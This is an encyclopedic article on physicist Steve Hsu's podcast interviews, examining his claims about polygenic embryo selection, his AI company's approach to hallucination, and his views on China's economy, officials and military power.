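# Steve Hsu as a podcast guest on AI, China and human enhancement

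## Who Steve Hsu is and where he has been interviewed

Stephen "Steve" Hsu is a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University and a founder of four technology companies, including the embryo-testing firm Genomic Prediction. He has kept a blog since 2004 and hosts a podcast, *Manifold*. Between 2022 and 2026 he was also a guest on more than a dozen other podcasts, where he usually discussed choosing embryos by their DNA, the rise of China, or advanced AI.

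### Physics, Michigan State and a Chinese family

Hsu grew up in Ames, Iowa. He studied at Caltech, where he played football and got to know the physicist Richard Feynman, and then at Berkeley. He was later a junior fellow at Harvard and an assistant professor at Yale. His physics research covers black holes, quantum information and quantum field theory. He directed the Institute of Theoretical Science at the University of Oregon until Michigan State recruited him in 2012 as its vice president for research. He told the political writer Richard Hanania, in *The Future of Humanity Is IVF Babies and Chinese Domination*, that the office oversaw $700 million a year in research spending. He left the post in the summer of 2020 and went back to being a professor, both in physics and in a department of computational mathematics, science and engineering that he had helped to create.

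Hsu's family history, which gave him no fondness for the Communist Party, is relevant to what he says about China. On the podcast *Deus Ex Machina*, he told the host, Bohan Lou, that his mother's father trained at the same Japanese military academy as Chiang Kai-shek, became a general in the Nationalist army that lost the civil war to the Communists, and briefly ran Taiwan's navy. Hsu's father, an aerodynamics specialist, had also been a Nationalist officer. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, relatives in Zhejiang province wrote to him about what the Cultural Revolution was doing to them, and he told his son their stories. Hsu first saw mainland China in 1992, in the special economic zone at Shenzhen. He still goes back, and spent three weeks there in the autumn of 2024. He released another set of travel impressions in March 2026.

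### Genomic Prediction and the business of embryo testing

Hsu came to genetics from another field. Around 2012, the price of reading DNA was falling fast, and he thought researchers would soon have hundreds of thousands of genomes. He expected that predicting a person's traits from them would become a machine learning problem.

Most of the traits he had in mind are polygenic, which means that thousands of genetic variants, each with a small effect, shape them together. Height is the standard example. A polygenic score is a prediction of such a trait from DNA, and the arithmetic is simple:

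$$S = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of variant $i$ that a person carries, and $\beta_i$ is the estimated effect of one copy. If one variant adds a millimetre of height per copy and another subtracts half a millimetre, someone with two copies of the first and one of the second is predicted to be 1.5 millimetres taller than someone with neither. Estimating the effects is the difficult part.

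Embryo selection uses these scores in IVF. A couple often has more viable embryos than they plan to implant. The clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, a laboratory reads the DNA, and the parents see the scores before choosing which to implant. Researchers usually state the expected gain in standard deviations, a measure of spread. On IQ tests, one standard deviation is 15 points.

Genomic Prediction sells laboratory testing of IVF embryos. In 2022 Hsu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company worked with 200 or 300 IVF clinics on six continents. He described its results as warnings about outliers, such as an embryo with an unusually high risk of breast cancer or heart disease. Another of his companies, Othram, uses DNA sequencing in forensic cases.

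Hsu has a direct commercial interest in the two things hosts most often ask him about. Genomic Prediction earns more when IVF patients believe that the scores are accurate enough to act on and that acting on them is morally acceptable. This interest is no secret, since Patel introduced him as the company's cofounder before asking any questions. But his figures for accuracy and benefit need support from people who do not sell the test. His estimates of how many clinics use it also come from someone with a stake in the company.

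### SuperFocus and his other ties to AI

Hsu founded his first company, SafeWeb, around 2000 to make internet privacy software. His latest, SuperFocus, sells AI to businesses. He describes it in most detail in Justin Grammens's interview, *Steve Hsu - Solving the Hallucination Problem*. His cofounder, Tushar Sheth, a lawyer and engineer who had served in the Obama White House, originally wanted to build an AI tutor for children, but the two concluded that they had to deal with hallucination first. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, so when it lacks a fact it often produces a false one that fits the sentence.

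Their remedy is to use the model for its command of language and keep the facts in a separate database. SuperFocus loads the customer's documents, such as price tables, booking policies or product manuals, into this database. When a user asks a question, small language models classify it and fetch the relevant passages. The software puts those passages in a prompt, a larger model uses them to write an answer, and another model checks it for errors. If the database holds nothing relevant, the user gets a reply to that effect and an invitation to rephrase. Engineers call the general technique retrieval-augmented generation. Hsu distinguished it from fine-tuning, or further training of the model itself. He said fine-tuning may teach a model the vocabulary of mobile phone contracts but does not stop it from inventing facts.

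At the time of that interview, SuperFocus was running pilots and talking to large call-centre companies. Hsu said it had raised money easily, though at far lower valuations than investors were giving the companies that build the underlying models. He told Grammens that language models are already very capable, but that nobody should trust one without extra engineering around it. Both claims may be true, but SuperFocus also benefits if customers believe them.

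He has since developed closer ties to the companies that build AI models. In *AI and Frontier Science Research*, the abstract of a talk for Tsinghua University in Beijing, Hsu mentions working with leading US AI labs to make their models better at research. The abstract also describes his late 2025 paper as the first in theoretical physics whose main ideas came from an AI model. The model was OpenAI's GPT-5, and *Physics Letters B* accepted the paper after peer review. He also recruits for Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments and tests for the top labs' models. On the web page for one *Manifold* episode, he advertises jobs there paying up to $500,000, calls the people at the company friends, and includes an application link containing his name. His standard biography adds that he advises venture capital and other investment firms. These ties are relevant when he predicts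 rapid progress in AI, though they don't make the prediction wrong.

### The blog and the podcast

Many of his hosts first came across him through his blog, *Information Processing*. Its early posts include warnings in 2004 and 2005 about the American housing bubble, as well as forecasts of Chinese growth, so it is useful for checking what he later says he predicted. He now also writes on Substack.

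*Manifold* began on 24 January 2019 and had reached 173 episodes by 8 October 2026, according to its directory entry on Pod Engine. New episodes usually appear every two weeks. Hsu interviews physicists, founders, geneticists and writers on China. Sometimes he talks alone, as in *State of AI, Summer 2026* (Hsu, 2026), which covers AI in mathematics and physics, AI systems that improve themselves, and competition with China. In early 2026 he released interviews he had filmed for *Dreamers and Doomers*, a documentary about the San Francisco Bay Area on the eve of human-level AI.

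The feed also includes crossover episodes, which are interviews he gave to other podcasts and then released on his own show. The episode list in Play Podcasts' *Manifold* gives dates for eight of them.

### The guest appearances

Hsu's first invitations were to talk about genetics. The public radio programme *Radiolab* featured him in 2019, and his August 2022 conversation with Patel lasted more than two hours, most of it about embryos and intelligence. Hanania had planned to discuss the same subjects with him in February 2022, but they first talked about Ukraine and the Chinese system for about an hour.

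From 2024, the interviews are more often about AI. The timestamps for Erik Torenberg's *Steve Hsu on the Future of Everything* include a segment on AI safety versus accelerationism, a dispute over whether to slow the technology down or speed it up. Two terms from that dispute come up repeatedly. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Chau's *Steve Hsu: Solving AI Hallucination* (2024) and *The difference between early and late AI adopters* (2025), an episode of Azeem Azhar's *Exponential View*, both discuss the problem that SuperFocus works on.

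In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the reported cost. The model was open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Hosts who wanted someone to explain both the physics and computing side and the Chinese side invited Hsu. Alexandra Kaschuta (2025), in *Steve Hsu - AI Arms Race*, asked how real America's lead was and whether Chinese researchers share the Western worry about AGI. The notes to Rational Optimist Society's *A “Sputnik moment” for American AI* list DeepSeek alongside quantum computing and Chinese weapons. *Multipolarity*, a podcast on great-power politics, had already interviewed him after the American election in *Steve Hsu on China, Tech, and Trumpism 2.0* (2024). He returned for *Steve Hsu on China's Tech Frontiers* (2025), which covered robotics, semiconductors and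 materials as well as AI. Razib Khan, who writes about genetics and history, devoted an interview to whether China innovates.

DeepSeek also reopened an argument about US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Washington introduced them in Donald Trump's first term and widened them under Joe Biden to hold back Chinese technology. Hsu appeared opposite Ryan Fedasiuk on *Have America’s chips controls backfired?*, an episode of The Spectator's podcast *Chinese Whispers*. Fedasiuk is a former State Department adviser on China who works on AI governance at The Future Society, a nonprofit.

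That debate is unusual, because most of his hosts already like his work and several know him. Hanania had been a guest on *Manifold* the week before, and said in his introduction that the two of them found little to disagree about. Patel opened by calling himself a big fan. Brian Chau was a guest on *Manifold* in September 2026. The host who has interviewed Hsu most often, who goes by Alf and runs *Seeking Truth From Facts*, introduces him as a good friend of the show. Friendly hosts let Hsu develop his ideas at length, so the transcripts show in detail what he thinks. The interviews are a weaker test of whether he is right, because a friendly host may not question a weak step in his reasoning.

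Full transcripts are available for some conversations, but others have only show notes, which list the topics but not what Hsu said about them. In the table, the dates for *Deus Ex Machina*, *Information Theory* and *Seeking Truth From Facts* are their release dates on *Manifold*.

| Date | Podcast and host | Main subjects | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Radiolab* | Embryo testing and intelligence | Broadcast episode |
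| 1 February 2022 (recorded) | *CSPI Podcast*, Richard Hanania | Ukraine, China, embryo selection | Full transcript |
| August 2022 | Dwarkesh Patel | Embryo selection, intelligence | Full transcript |
| Undated, about 2023 | *Conversations on Applied AI*, Justin Grammens | SuperFocus, hallucination | Full transcript |
| 12 January 2024 | *Upstream*, Erik Torenberg | Universities, fertility, AI and jobs, China | Show notes |
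| 3 April 2024 | *From the New World*, Brian Chau | Hallucination in AI | Show notes |
| 12 September 2024 | *Seeking Truth From Facts*, Alf | China's economy and political system | Show notes |
| 26 September 2024 | *Deus Ex Machina*, Bohan Lou | Family, China, genomics, free will | Full transcript |
| 24 October 2024 | *Seeking Truth From Facts*, Alf | Iran, missile defence, Chinese development | Show notes |
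| 12 December 2024 | Multipolarity | China, technology, Trump's second term | Show notes |
| 19 December 2024 | *Information Theory*, anonymous host | Physics, genomics, research funding, Trump | Show notes |
| February 2025 | *Chinese Whispers*, The Spectator | Export controls (debate with Ryan Fedasiuk) | Show notes |
| 25 February 2025 | *Subversive*, Alexandra Kaschuta | AI in China and the West | Show notes |
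| Undated, discusses DeepSeek | Rational Optimist Society | DeepSeek, quantum computing, Chinese weapons | Show notes |
| 24 April 2025 | *Seeking Truth From Facts*, Alf | DeepSeek, Chinese meritocracy, tariffs | Full transcript |
| 30 April 2025 | *Exponential View*, Azeem Azhar | AI agents, hallucination, jobs | Show notes |
| July 2025 | Razib Khan | Chinese innovation, American regulation | Show notes |
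| 24 July 2025 | Multipolarity | China's technological frontiers | Show notes |
| 25 September 2025 | *Seeking Truth From Facts*, Alf | Chinese weapons, India, Ukraine | Show notes |
| 15 January 2026 | *Seeking Truth From Facts*, Alf | US-China rivalry, Taiwan, Venezuela | Show notes |
| 23 April 2026 | *Seeking Truth From Facts*, Alf | The Iran war and missiles | Episode listing |

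## The Dwarkesh Patel interview: embryo selection and human intelligence

Hsu's conversation with Patel in August 2022 contains his most detailed case for changing human traits through genetics. It has three premises: the effects of genetic variants mostly add up, different traits mostly depend on different variants, and evolution has left a lot of useful variation unused. If all three hold, parents can change a trait a little by choosing among embryos, and engineers could one day change it greatly by editing them.

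### Why traits could move so far

A trait is additive if each variant has the same effect whatever else is in the genome. When Hsu entered the field, many biologists expected variants to interact in complicated ways. He doubts this because of an argument from Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics. Suppose larger rats start to leave more offspring. Selection can't do much with a group of genes that increases size only in combination, because sexual reproduction breaks up the group in the next generation. A variant that increases size on its own still does so in the offspring that inherit it, so selection acts mainly on additive variants. Hsu accepts that bodies contain intricate genetic machinery, but he thinks all humans share it and differ mostly in small adjustments to it.

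Hsu (2014) gave a further reason in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*. If the variants that lower a trait are rare, few people carry two that interact, so interactions explain little of the differences between people.

Other geneticists have come to accept this view, at least for height. Alex Young, a statistical geneticist at UCLA, had hoped that interactions would matter. But he told Hsu on the Manifold episode *Embryo Selection and Frontier Genomics with Dr. Alex Young* that the additive model seems to explain nearly all of height's heritability, the share of variation in height that comes from genetic differences. Interactions are important in yeast experiments, though, and Young thinks they may still explain some odd results in humans.

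The evidence that traits use separate variants is weaker. Hsu's group built predictors for about 20 diseases and found only modest overlap between the variants they used, which means parents choosing among embryos can lower several risks at once. The group calculated that choosing among ten embryos by a combined health score would add about four healthy years of life. Hsu also argued that the genome has room for many independent traits. Two people differ at a few million places, so 1,000 traits could vary independently if each needed 1,000 variants. For height and intelligence, he assumes about 10,000 variants each, which would leave room for only a few hundred such traits. Traits could still share variants even if the genome has room for them to be separate, and the overlap his group measured was between diseases.

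Patel asked why natural selection had not already made everyone healthy and clever. Hsu replied that farming changed the human environment only about 10,000 years ago, and that common diseases mostly strike after people have had children. When thousands of variants each have a tiny effect, selection on any one is also weak. Breeders have shown how much variation can remain. Wild hens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay nearly one a day. In a maize experiment that Hsu cites, more than 100 generations of selection have separated the high-oil and low-oil strains by 32 times the original standard deviation.

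### How much data a trait needs

To use this variation, someone first has to find the variants. A study may have a million candidate sites and fewer people than sites, which is too little for ordinary regression. People also inherit DNA in chunks, so neighbouring variants carry nearly the same information, and a simple method would count one effect several times. Hsu uses L1-penalised regression, which chooses the effects $\beta_i$ that minimise

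$$\sum_j \Big(y_j - \sum_i \beta_i x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\beta_i|$$

Here $y_j$ is the height of person $j$ and $x_{ij}$ is that person's number of copies of variant $i$. The first term measures the prediction error. The second adds a penalty for every effect that is not zero, so the method keeps a variant only when it reduces the error by more than the penalty, and most effects end up at exactly zero.

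Mathematicians, including Terence Tao, had proved theorems about when such methods succeed. The number of people needed depends mainly on how many variants affect the trait and only weakly on how many candidate variants there are. Accuracy is poor until the sample reaches a threshold, then rises sharply. Hsu put the threshold at roughly 30 people per relevant variant for a trait that is half heritable, and used 100 as a round figure. For 10,000 variants, those figures give a sample of 300,000 to a million people.

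Hsu told Patel that his group had predicted in 2012 that predicting height from DNA would require at least a few hundred thousand genomes. Around 2017 they obtained half a million, and he said accuracy jumped where they expected. He joked that Roko's basilisk would give him some credit for this, referring to a thought experiment in which a powerful future AI punishes people who did not help to create it. The joke is one of only two references to advanced AI in the interview. The other comes when he praises Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on genetics and technology who had also written about GPT-3 and the risks of misaligned AI.

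The height result is a success, though Hsu has sometimes overstated it. On *Radiolab* (2019) he said the predictor was accurate to within about an inch. Men's heights have a standard deviation of two and a half to three inches, so if an inch is the standard error, the predictor explains at least 84 per cent of the variation. That is more than the 75 to 79 per cent that his 2014 paper gives as the total genetic share for men. In 2024 he gave Bohan Lou a more believable figure of "a few centimetres".

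Hsu's forecast for intelligence has not come true on time. In 2014 he expected useful prediction of both height and cognitive ability within ten years. In 2022 he said one or two million genomes with good test scores would give an IQ predictor with a standard error of perhaps 10 points. The genomes exist, but few come with scores. Hsu said a 12-minute test would be cheap and accurate enough, and he blamed the lack of scores on researchers' fear of controversy. Young also described American data committees that refuse access for research on intelligence. These obstacles may well explain the delay, but they also mean that nobody has yet tested Hsu's threshold for intelligence.

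### A hundred edits per standard deviation

Hsu told Patel that if 10,000 variants control height, changing about 100 of them would make someone one standard deviation taller, and changing 500 would produce a seven-footer. The reasoning is the same as for coin tosses. Suppose that every variant has an equal effect and that half of all copies in the population are the helpful version. A person has two copies of each variant, which makes 20,000 tosses. The number of helpful copies then varies between people with a standard deviation of

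$$\sqrt{2N \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \sqrt{N/2} \approx 71$$

Hsu leaves out the constants and uses $\sqrt{N} = 100$. The figure of 71 covers only genetic differences. If genes account for half of the variation in a trait, as they may for intelligence, one standard deviation of the trait takes $71/\sqrt{0.5}$, or 100 changes. If the rarer version of each variant makes up only one copy in ten, the genetic figure falls to 42 and the figure for the whole trait to about 60. The estimate of 100 is therefore good to within a factor of about two. When Hsu tried to measure the number directly, he got roughly 40, but the noise in his data was larger than the signal.

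In reality, variants differ in the size of their effects, so an editor who started with the largest would need fewer changes. Knowing which variants to edit is harder, because a predictor often relies on a variant that sits near the one with the biological effect, and changing that neighbour would do nothing. Hsu expected that in about ten years researchers would be able to identify the causal variants and edit many sites accurately at once.

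He drew his most dramatic conclusion from this arithmetic in *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, a 2014 essay for the magazine *Nautilus*. If 100 changes are worth one standard deviation and there are 10,000 variants to improve, a person with every helpful version would be 100 standard deviations above average, with an IQ above 1,000. A simple model in the paper published the same year gives a much lower number. In that model, the average person carries 1,000 of 10,000 possible harmful variants, and someone three standard deviations above average carries 900, so removing all 1,000 would raise the average person by about 30 standard deviations.

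Even 30 would be far beyond anyone who has ever lived. But both figures assume that genetic effects keep adding up in people very unlike any geneticists have studied. Hsu admitted that IQ might mean nothing at such levels, and he told Patel, in discussing lifespan, that nonlinear effects would matter at some point. He repeated the figure of 100 standard deviations a year later in *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, also for *Nautilus*. There he predicted that editing embryos for intelligence would probably have begun by 2050, and that smarter people would be designing the smarter machines.

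### What parents gain by choosing

Embryo selection cannot come close to this, because parents can choose only among the combinations their own DNA happens to produce. The possible gain follows from the accuracy of the score. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so Hsu's hoped-for error of 10 points corresponds to a correlation between score and IQ of

$$r = \sqrt{1 - (10/15)^2} \approx 0.75$$

The expected advantage of the best of $n$ embryos over a random one is then

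$$\text{gain} = i_n \times r \times \frac{15}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $i_n$ is how far the highest of $n$ random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. For ten draws it is 1.54. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because siblings differ by only half as much genetic variance as the general population. The result for ten embryos is about 12 points.

| Correlation of score with IQ | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 20 |
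|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 points | 5 points | 6 points |
| 0.45 | 6 points | 7 points | 9 points |
| 0.75 | 9 points | 12 points | 15 points |

These figures are ideal, since they assume that every embryo could become a child and that the score predicts IQ as well between siblings as between strangers. Even so, they are lower than the "15 or more IQ points" that Hsu promised in 2014 to parents choosing among ten embryos. A gain that large would require a correlation of about 0.92 between score and IQ, although the same essay expected an error of 10 points.

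Hsu told Patel that young egg donors sometimes produce 60 to 100 eggs in one cycle, and that laboratories might eventually make eggs from skin cells. Each additional embryo adds less to the gain from selection. Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of ten would raise the ideal gain from 12 IQ points to about 26.

The scores available so far have a much weaker correlation with IQ than 0.75. Hsu put it at 0.3 to 0.4 on *Radiolab* in 2019, and gave Lou the same range five years later. He compared it to the correlation between SAT scores and college grades. *Radiolab*'s host, Pat Walters, asked Dan Benjamin about this. Benjamin is an economist who helped found the consortium behind much of the data. He said that if you pick two people at random, the one with the higher score has had more schooling about 60 per cent of the time. He expected about 55 per cent for embryos.

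The two men described the same accuracy, because a correlation of 0.3 lets you rank two strangers correctly 60 per cent of the time. They disagreed about whether that is accurate enough to use on an individual, and about how well it works for siblings. Benjamin's figure of 55 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. If genetic scores for IQ had the same correlation, choosing the best of ten embryos would gain only about 2.5 IQ points.

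A genetic score can be less accurate when comparing siblings because it partly reflects the family environment, which siblings share. Young described a 2018 study he coauthored, which found that the link between genetic scores and schooling was roughly half as strong within families. Hsu's group also saw a large drop for schooling when it tested its predictors on 20,000 pairs of siblings. Hsu told Patel that scores built from intelligence tests lost much less accuracy. Parents therefore have reason to ask what kind of data a company used to build its score.

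By 2026 the estimates were higher. Young told Hsu that Herasight, an embryo-testing company he works with, expected a couple of European ancestry with 20 embryos to gain up to about nine points on average. This implies a correlation near 0.45, which would give a gain of about seven points with ten embryos. The company based its estimate on simulations, and the estimate refers to underlying ability, which no test measures perfectly. No one has yet compared the IQs of children chosen this way with those of their siblings. Both men have a stake in the field. Young complained that academic papers from around 2018 and 2019, including one by Shai Carmi, had been too gloomy. Hsu thought their calculations were sound but objected to their titles and framing. Given the accuracy of genetic scores at the time, a gain of a few points was a reasonable estimate, and better scores have since raised it.

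Hsu thinks the average gain gets too much attention. He told Lou that even a weak score can reduce the chance of a very bad outcome, and compared this to insuring a house. The arithmetic supports this. With a correlation of 0.35 and ten embryos, choosing the highest score would cut an average couple's chance of having a child in the bottom 5 per cent for IQ to about 2 per cent, again assuming the score predicts equally well between siblings.

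### The objections

Patel read Hsu a passage in which Gwern predicted that only a modest share of the population would ever use embryo selection, because IVF is expensive, slow and painful and many people dislike new reproductive technology. Hsu replied that IVF already accounted for one birth in ten in Denmark and 3 to 5 per cent in the United States. Most of these parents had their embryos screened for chromosome errors, so he could not imagine them refusing another report that costs almost nothing to produce. This is a good answer about IVF patients, but Gwern's prediction was about the whole population, and Hsu conceded that IVF might never pass 10 or 20 per cent of the population. He had been bolder in February 2022, when he told Hanania that he wouldn't be surprised if IVF exceeded 10 per cent of births in every Western country within five years.

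Benjamin warned on *Radiolab* that nobody knows how the variants work, so parents who select for intelligence could unknowingly raise the risk of mental illness. When Patel asked about such trade-offs, Hsu mentioned a suggested link between schizophrenia and creativity and conceded that it might be real. But he said that with 10,000 or more variants to choose from, a genetic engineer can avoid the ones with side effects and use others. He pointed to historical geniuses who were healthy, sociable and even athletic as proof that good combinations exist. His argument works for an editor who knows what every variant does, but parents with ten embryos can't pick variants one at a time, so they still face the trade-offs.

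Hsu readily accepted that the scores work less well for people of non-European ancestry, and called this a "huge problem". Most of the data comes from Europeans, and a variant that reliably marks a nearby causal variant in Britain may not do so in South Asia. Benjamin said the cognitive score pretty much failed for non-Europeans. Hsu expected new biobanks to solve this within about five years. Four years later, Herasight's nine-point estimate was still for European couples.

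This adds to the worry about inequality, since the rich will have access first. Patel raised the possibility that society would split into two groups that keep drifting apart, because people with good genes could better afford the treatments. Hsu called the concern fair but added that Americans already tolerate many people lacking health care. He proposed public provision, with more embryos or more extensive edits for families who start out below average. He had made a similar proposal in 2014, warning that the alternative was inequality of a kind never seen before. The plan depends on governments paying for IVF on a large scale, and his example of angry protests over the long-lived Trump grandchildren suggests he expects the rich to be well ahead by then.

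*Radiolab* put the oldest of these objections, the charge of eugenics, to Hsu most directly, after an episode on the history of the movement. He said that dehumanising less able people is extremely dangerous, but that Hitler is no reason to abandon a field of research. He asked Walters whether, if he had a sister with ten embryos, he would tell her that one was predicted to fall in the lowest 1 per cent for cognitive ability. She would discard most of them anyway, Hsu said, and embryologists often choose by shape. Walters agreed that he would want to help her, but he doubted that an IQ prediction is much of a guide to how good a life will be, and he feared that parents would mistake a raised risk for a diagnosis.

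Hsu's example is persuasive for the case he chose, but it helps less with the choice between two healthy embryos, which most parents would face. He told Walters that nobody was trying to optimise a single trait, and at the time his company planned to flag only a high risk of intellectual disability. It had not yet issued such a warning. By 2024 it had stopped estimating cognitive ability because, he told Lou, the subject was too controversial. His essays and his conversation with Patel go well beyond this policy, and critics who object to the larger ambition are responding to things he has written.

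### China and the intelligence project

Patel wondered whether China might build an intelligence predictor first and keep the advantage, since the predictor would work best on Chinese people. Hsu said that even Singapore, Taiwan or Estonia had enough people to build one in secret. But he thought the idea was "a little bit too science-fictiony", because the leaders of such countries are not transhumanists who read blogs like his. He did not expect anything so exciting to happen, but did not rule it out.

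Hsu told Hanania that he had tried something similar himself in about 2010, when he persuaded BGI, a gene-sequencing company in Shenzhen, to search for variants linked to intelligence. His team recruited thousands of volunteers who were about three standard deviations above average. BGI had grown on local government money, but it then came under pressure to make a profit, so it turned to prenatal tests and never finished the sequencing. The samples are still in Shenzhen, where he can't access them. Hsu believes the project would have been the first to find such variants.

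China's Ministry of Education refused to let Hsu's team include students who had done well in the science and mathematics Olympiads, even with their parents' consent, because of strict rules on genetic privacy. In Hsu's experience, Chinese couples are far more open to embryo selection and editing than Western couples, and don't associate it with the Nazis. Chinese scientists are more cautious. Hsu told Lou that many researchers in China and Taiwan trained in the United States, know what their American colleagues find offensive, and avoid work they consider scientifically worthwhile.

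## Interviews on the rise of China: Richard Hanania, Bohan Lou and Razib Khan

Hsu is a professional researcher in genetics but an amateur on China, and he told Hanania that he was "not a super expert" on how its officials rise. He has watched the country for more than 30 years, though, and he gave his fullest account of it in their conversation of 1 February 2022. He argued that China had become a peer competitor, meaning a rival that can match the United States in technology, industry and war. He said that people in national security already knew this, but that few in the West were ready for what it would feel like.

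### Talent, status and a new cold war

Hsu's case begins with people. He told Hanania that China would soon have perhaps ten times as many highly able PhDs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) as the United States. It has four times the population, and its students are about twice as likely to choose STEM. A larger share of them also reach the top level in PISA, the international school tests. If that share is $k$ times the American one, the ratio is

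$$4 \times 2 \times k$$

so $k$ needs to be only 1.25 to give a factor of ten. On his blog in October 2022, Hsu guessed that $k$ was at least "several", which would put the ratio above 20.

The evidence for a large $k$ is thin. China entered only four of its richest regions in the 2018 PISA round. Hsu's blog post used Asian American pupils in Michigan as a stand-in for Chinese ones, and they were about six times as likely as white pupils to reach the top SAT band. But in December 2023 he wrote on the same blog that selective immigration partly explains the scores of some American groups. The projected gap in doctorates is much smaller. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology projected in 2021 that by 2025 China would award about 77,000 STEM doctorates a year and the United States about 40,000. Hsu was counting only the most able, and he allowed "a decade or two"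 in the post, so his forecast could still come true.

Hsu expected China's rise to shock the West far more than Japan's did in the 1980s. Japan had about half of America's population and, as Hanania pointed out, Americans saw it as a fellow democracy. Hsu expected the shock to come when China became the largest economy or dominated Asia. By a common measure that adjusts for local prices, China's economy passed America's in the mid-2010s, and few people in the West noticed. As a guide to the coming confrontation, Hsu recommended *War Without Mercy*, John Dower's history of the brutality of the Pacific War. He said that almost all Asians know the West wants to keep them down, but offered no evidence beyond his own experience.

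Hsu also feared a cold war. He thought military planners were right to warn about China, since they have to study worst cases. But he saw a problem when arms makers want an enemy to justify their sales and the press and the CIA try to sway public opinion. Hanania doubted that a country as divided as the United States could unite against anyone. Hsu replied that he had often heard China called the one issue both parties agree on. He was largely right about policy. Biden imposed sweeping chip controls that October, and in April 2025 Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods passed 100 per cent before the two governments agreed to lower them.

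### How an outsider should judge China

Hsu explained to Lou why he discounts experts. As a boy he heard professors praise Mao's China at dinner, then heard his father's stories of the Cultural Revolution at home. Hsu concluded that expertise means something only in fields, such as mathematics, where a mistake will quickly "punch you in the face". Elsewhere, he said, people reason by "word calculus", with no data or equations, and become far too confident.

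Hsu's alternative is to check simple facts. When people told him that Chinese electric cars were junk, he posted reviews by owners in London, Sydney and Israel and asked whether the Communist Party had paid them all. He would go for advice on China to American entrepreneurs who have their products made there, such as a toy seller he knows who has visited Chinese factories for more than ten years.

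He gave Hanania a more modest rule for people who lack the time or don't know Chinese. They should hold their opinions with low confidence, accept that the system may be brittle or may work well for a generation or two, and watch the results. About ten years earlier, a colleague living in Shenzhen had suggested, as a test, watching how fast the leadership cleaned up Beijing's air, since the leaders breathe it too. The city's average level of fine particles fell from about 90 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 33 in 2021.

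This was a good test because the colleague chose it in advance. It was also a favourable one, since the problem affected the leaders themselves. Simple facts can refute the claim that Chinese cars are junk, but they can't settle how long the economy will keep growing.

People who distrust experts also have to decide whom to believe instead. Three weeks before the Hanania interview, Hsu reposted a comment by the writer Dmitry Orlov, who claimed, without giving evidence, that Western intelligence had organised the unrest in Kazakhstan. Hsu said Orlov might be wrong on any particular issue, but guaranteed that Orlov knew far more about certain topics than the experts on television.

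Critics call Hsu a shill for the Communist Party. He reminded Lou that his father had taught him what Mao did to their family, and said he wanted to understand the world as it is. He added that saying China has good infrastructure doesn't make him a communist. He gave a similar answer in July 2025 to Khan, whose notes describe Hsu as a proud Iowan who rejects the pro-China label and calls himself a realist. Hsu thinks the United States must assess China's strengths candidly to compete. Even if he has no sympathy for the Party, he could still be wrong about how strong China is.

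### Merit and corruption among officials

Hsu thinks Americans misunderstand the Chinese Communist Party because they picture Stalin's. He described it to Hanania as a pyramid of 90 million members in which an official needs 20 or 30 years to reach the top. Most of the 300 or so people at that level have run something like a city of ten million or a province the size of Germany. A separate branch of the Party investigates officials as they rise, checking whether they take bribes, how they raised their tax revenue and whether they faked their growth figures. Hsu recommended talks on the system by Eric X. Li, a Chinese venture capitalist whom he called something of an apologist for it.

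Hanania added that some political scientists have found that local leaders who deliver growth get promoted. This gives officials a reason to exaggerate growth, or to borrow and build whatever raises it that year. Wright (2024) argues in *China's Economy Has Peaked. Can Beijing Redefine its Goals?* that the official data have almost certainly overstated growth. Roach shows in *China's Economic Ascendancy?* that China has needed more and more capital to produce each unit of output. We would expect both findings if officials were chasing a growth target.

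Hsu was more guarded in April 2025, when Alf asked him on *Seeking Truth From Facts* whether the meritocracy was real. He said China has the trappings of one and its leaders sincerely want it to work, but there is still a lot of corruption. He said any Chinese businessman can name a relative who had to pay a bribe or an official whose family grew rich. He remembered the years before Xi Jinping took power as freewheeling and very corrupt, and he thought Xi had reduced corruption or at least driven it underground. He said finding out which would require large surveys, or even private detectives to trace the wealth of officials' families.

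He also defended posting officials far from home, a practice that goes back to the emperors, who wanted to keep administrators away from their relatives and friends. Singapore shows that well-paid, able officials can stay fairly honest, but Hsu did not know whether that could work in a country of more than a billion people.

### Missiles, carriers and blockades

Hsu's boldest claims to Hanania were about military power. He said that Chinese missiles would probably destroy any American carrier group that came close to Taiwan. A few months earlier, in a blog post titled *LEO SAR, hypersonics, and the death of the naval surface ship*, Hsu (2021) had set out his reasoning and mocked the idea of spending about $10 billion on a carrier that an enemy can track from space. Radar satellites in low orbit can locate large ships even at night or through cloud, and a launcher deep inside China then fires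 at that position. A carrier moving at 30 knots covers about 14 kilometres in 15 minutes, so the missile must find the ship on its own at the end of its flight.

Hsu (2021) returned to that last step in November, when satellite photographs showed a model ship on rails in the Chinese desert, with more than 30 kilometres of track so that it could imitate a carrier's evasive turns. He thought it "highly likely" that China had solved the problem some time ago. Air-to-air missiles already use smaller radars to find targets that are smaller and faster than a carrier. A manoeuvring missile is also hard to shoot down because the defender can't predict its path.

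Vernon replied to Hsu by name in *Are Surface Ships and Aircraft Carriers Obsolete?*, arguing that cheap countermeasures will make long-range anti-ship missiles less important. Hsu's comparison with aircraft is a good answer to the idea of hiding a carrier, but a weaker one to decoys, which pilots also use against missiles. From late 2023, American destroyers in the Red Sea shot down anti-ship ballistic missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. Those missiles were cruder and far fewer than China's, so the US Navy's success is only weak evidence of how it would fare against hundreds of modern ones.

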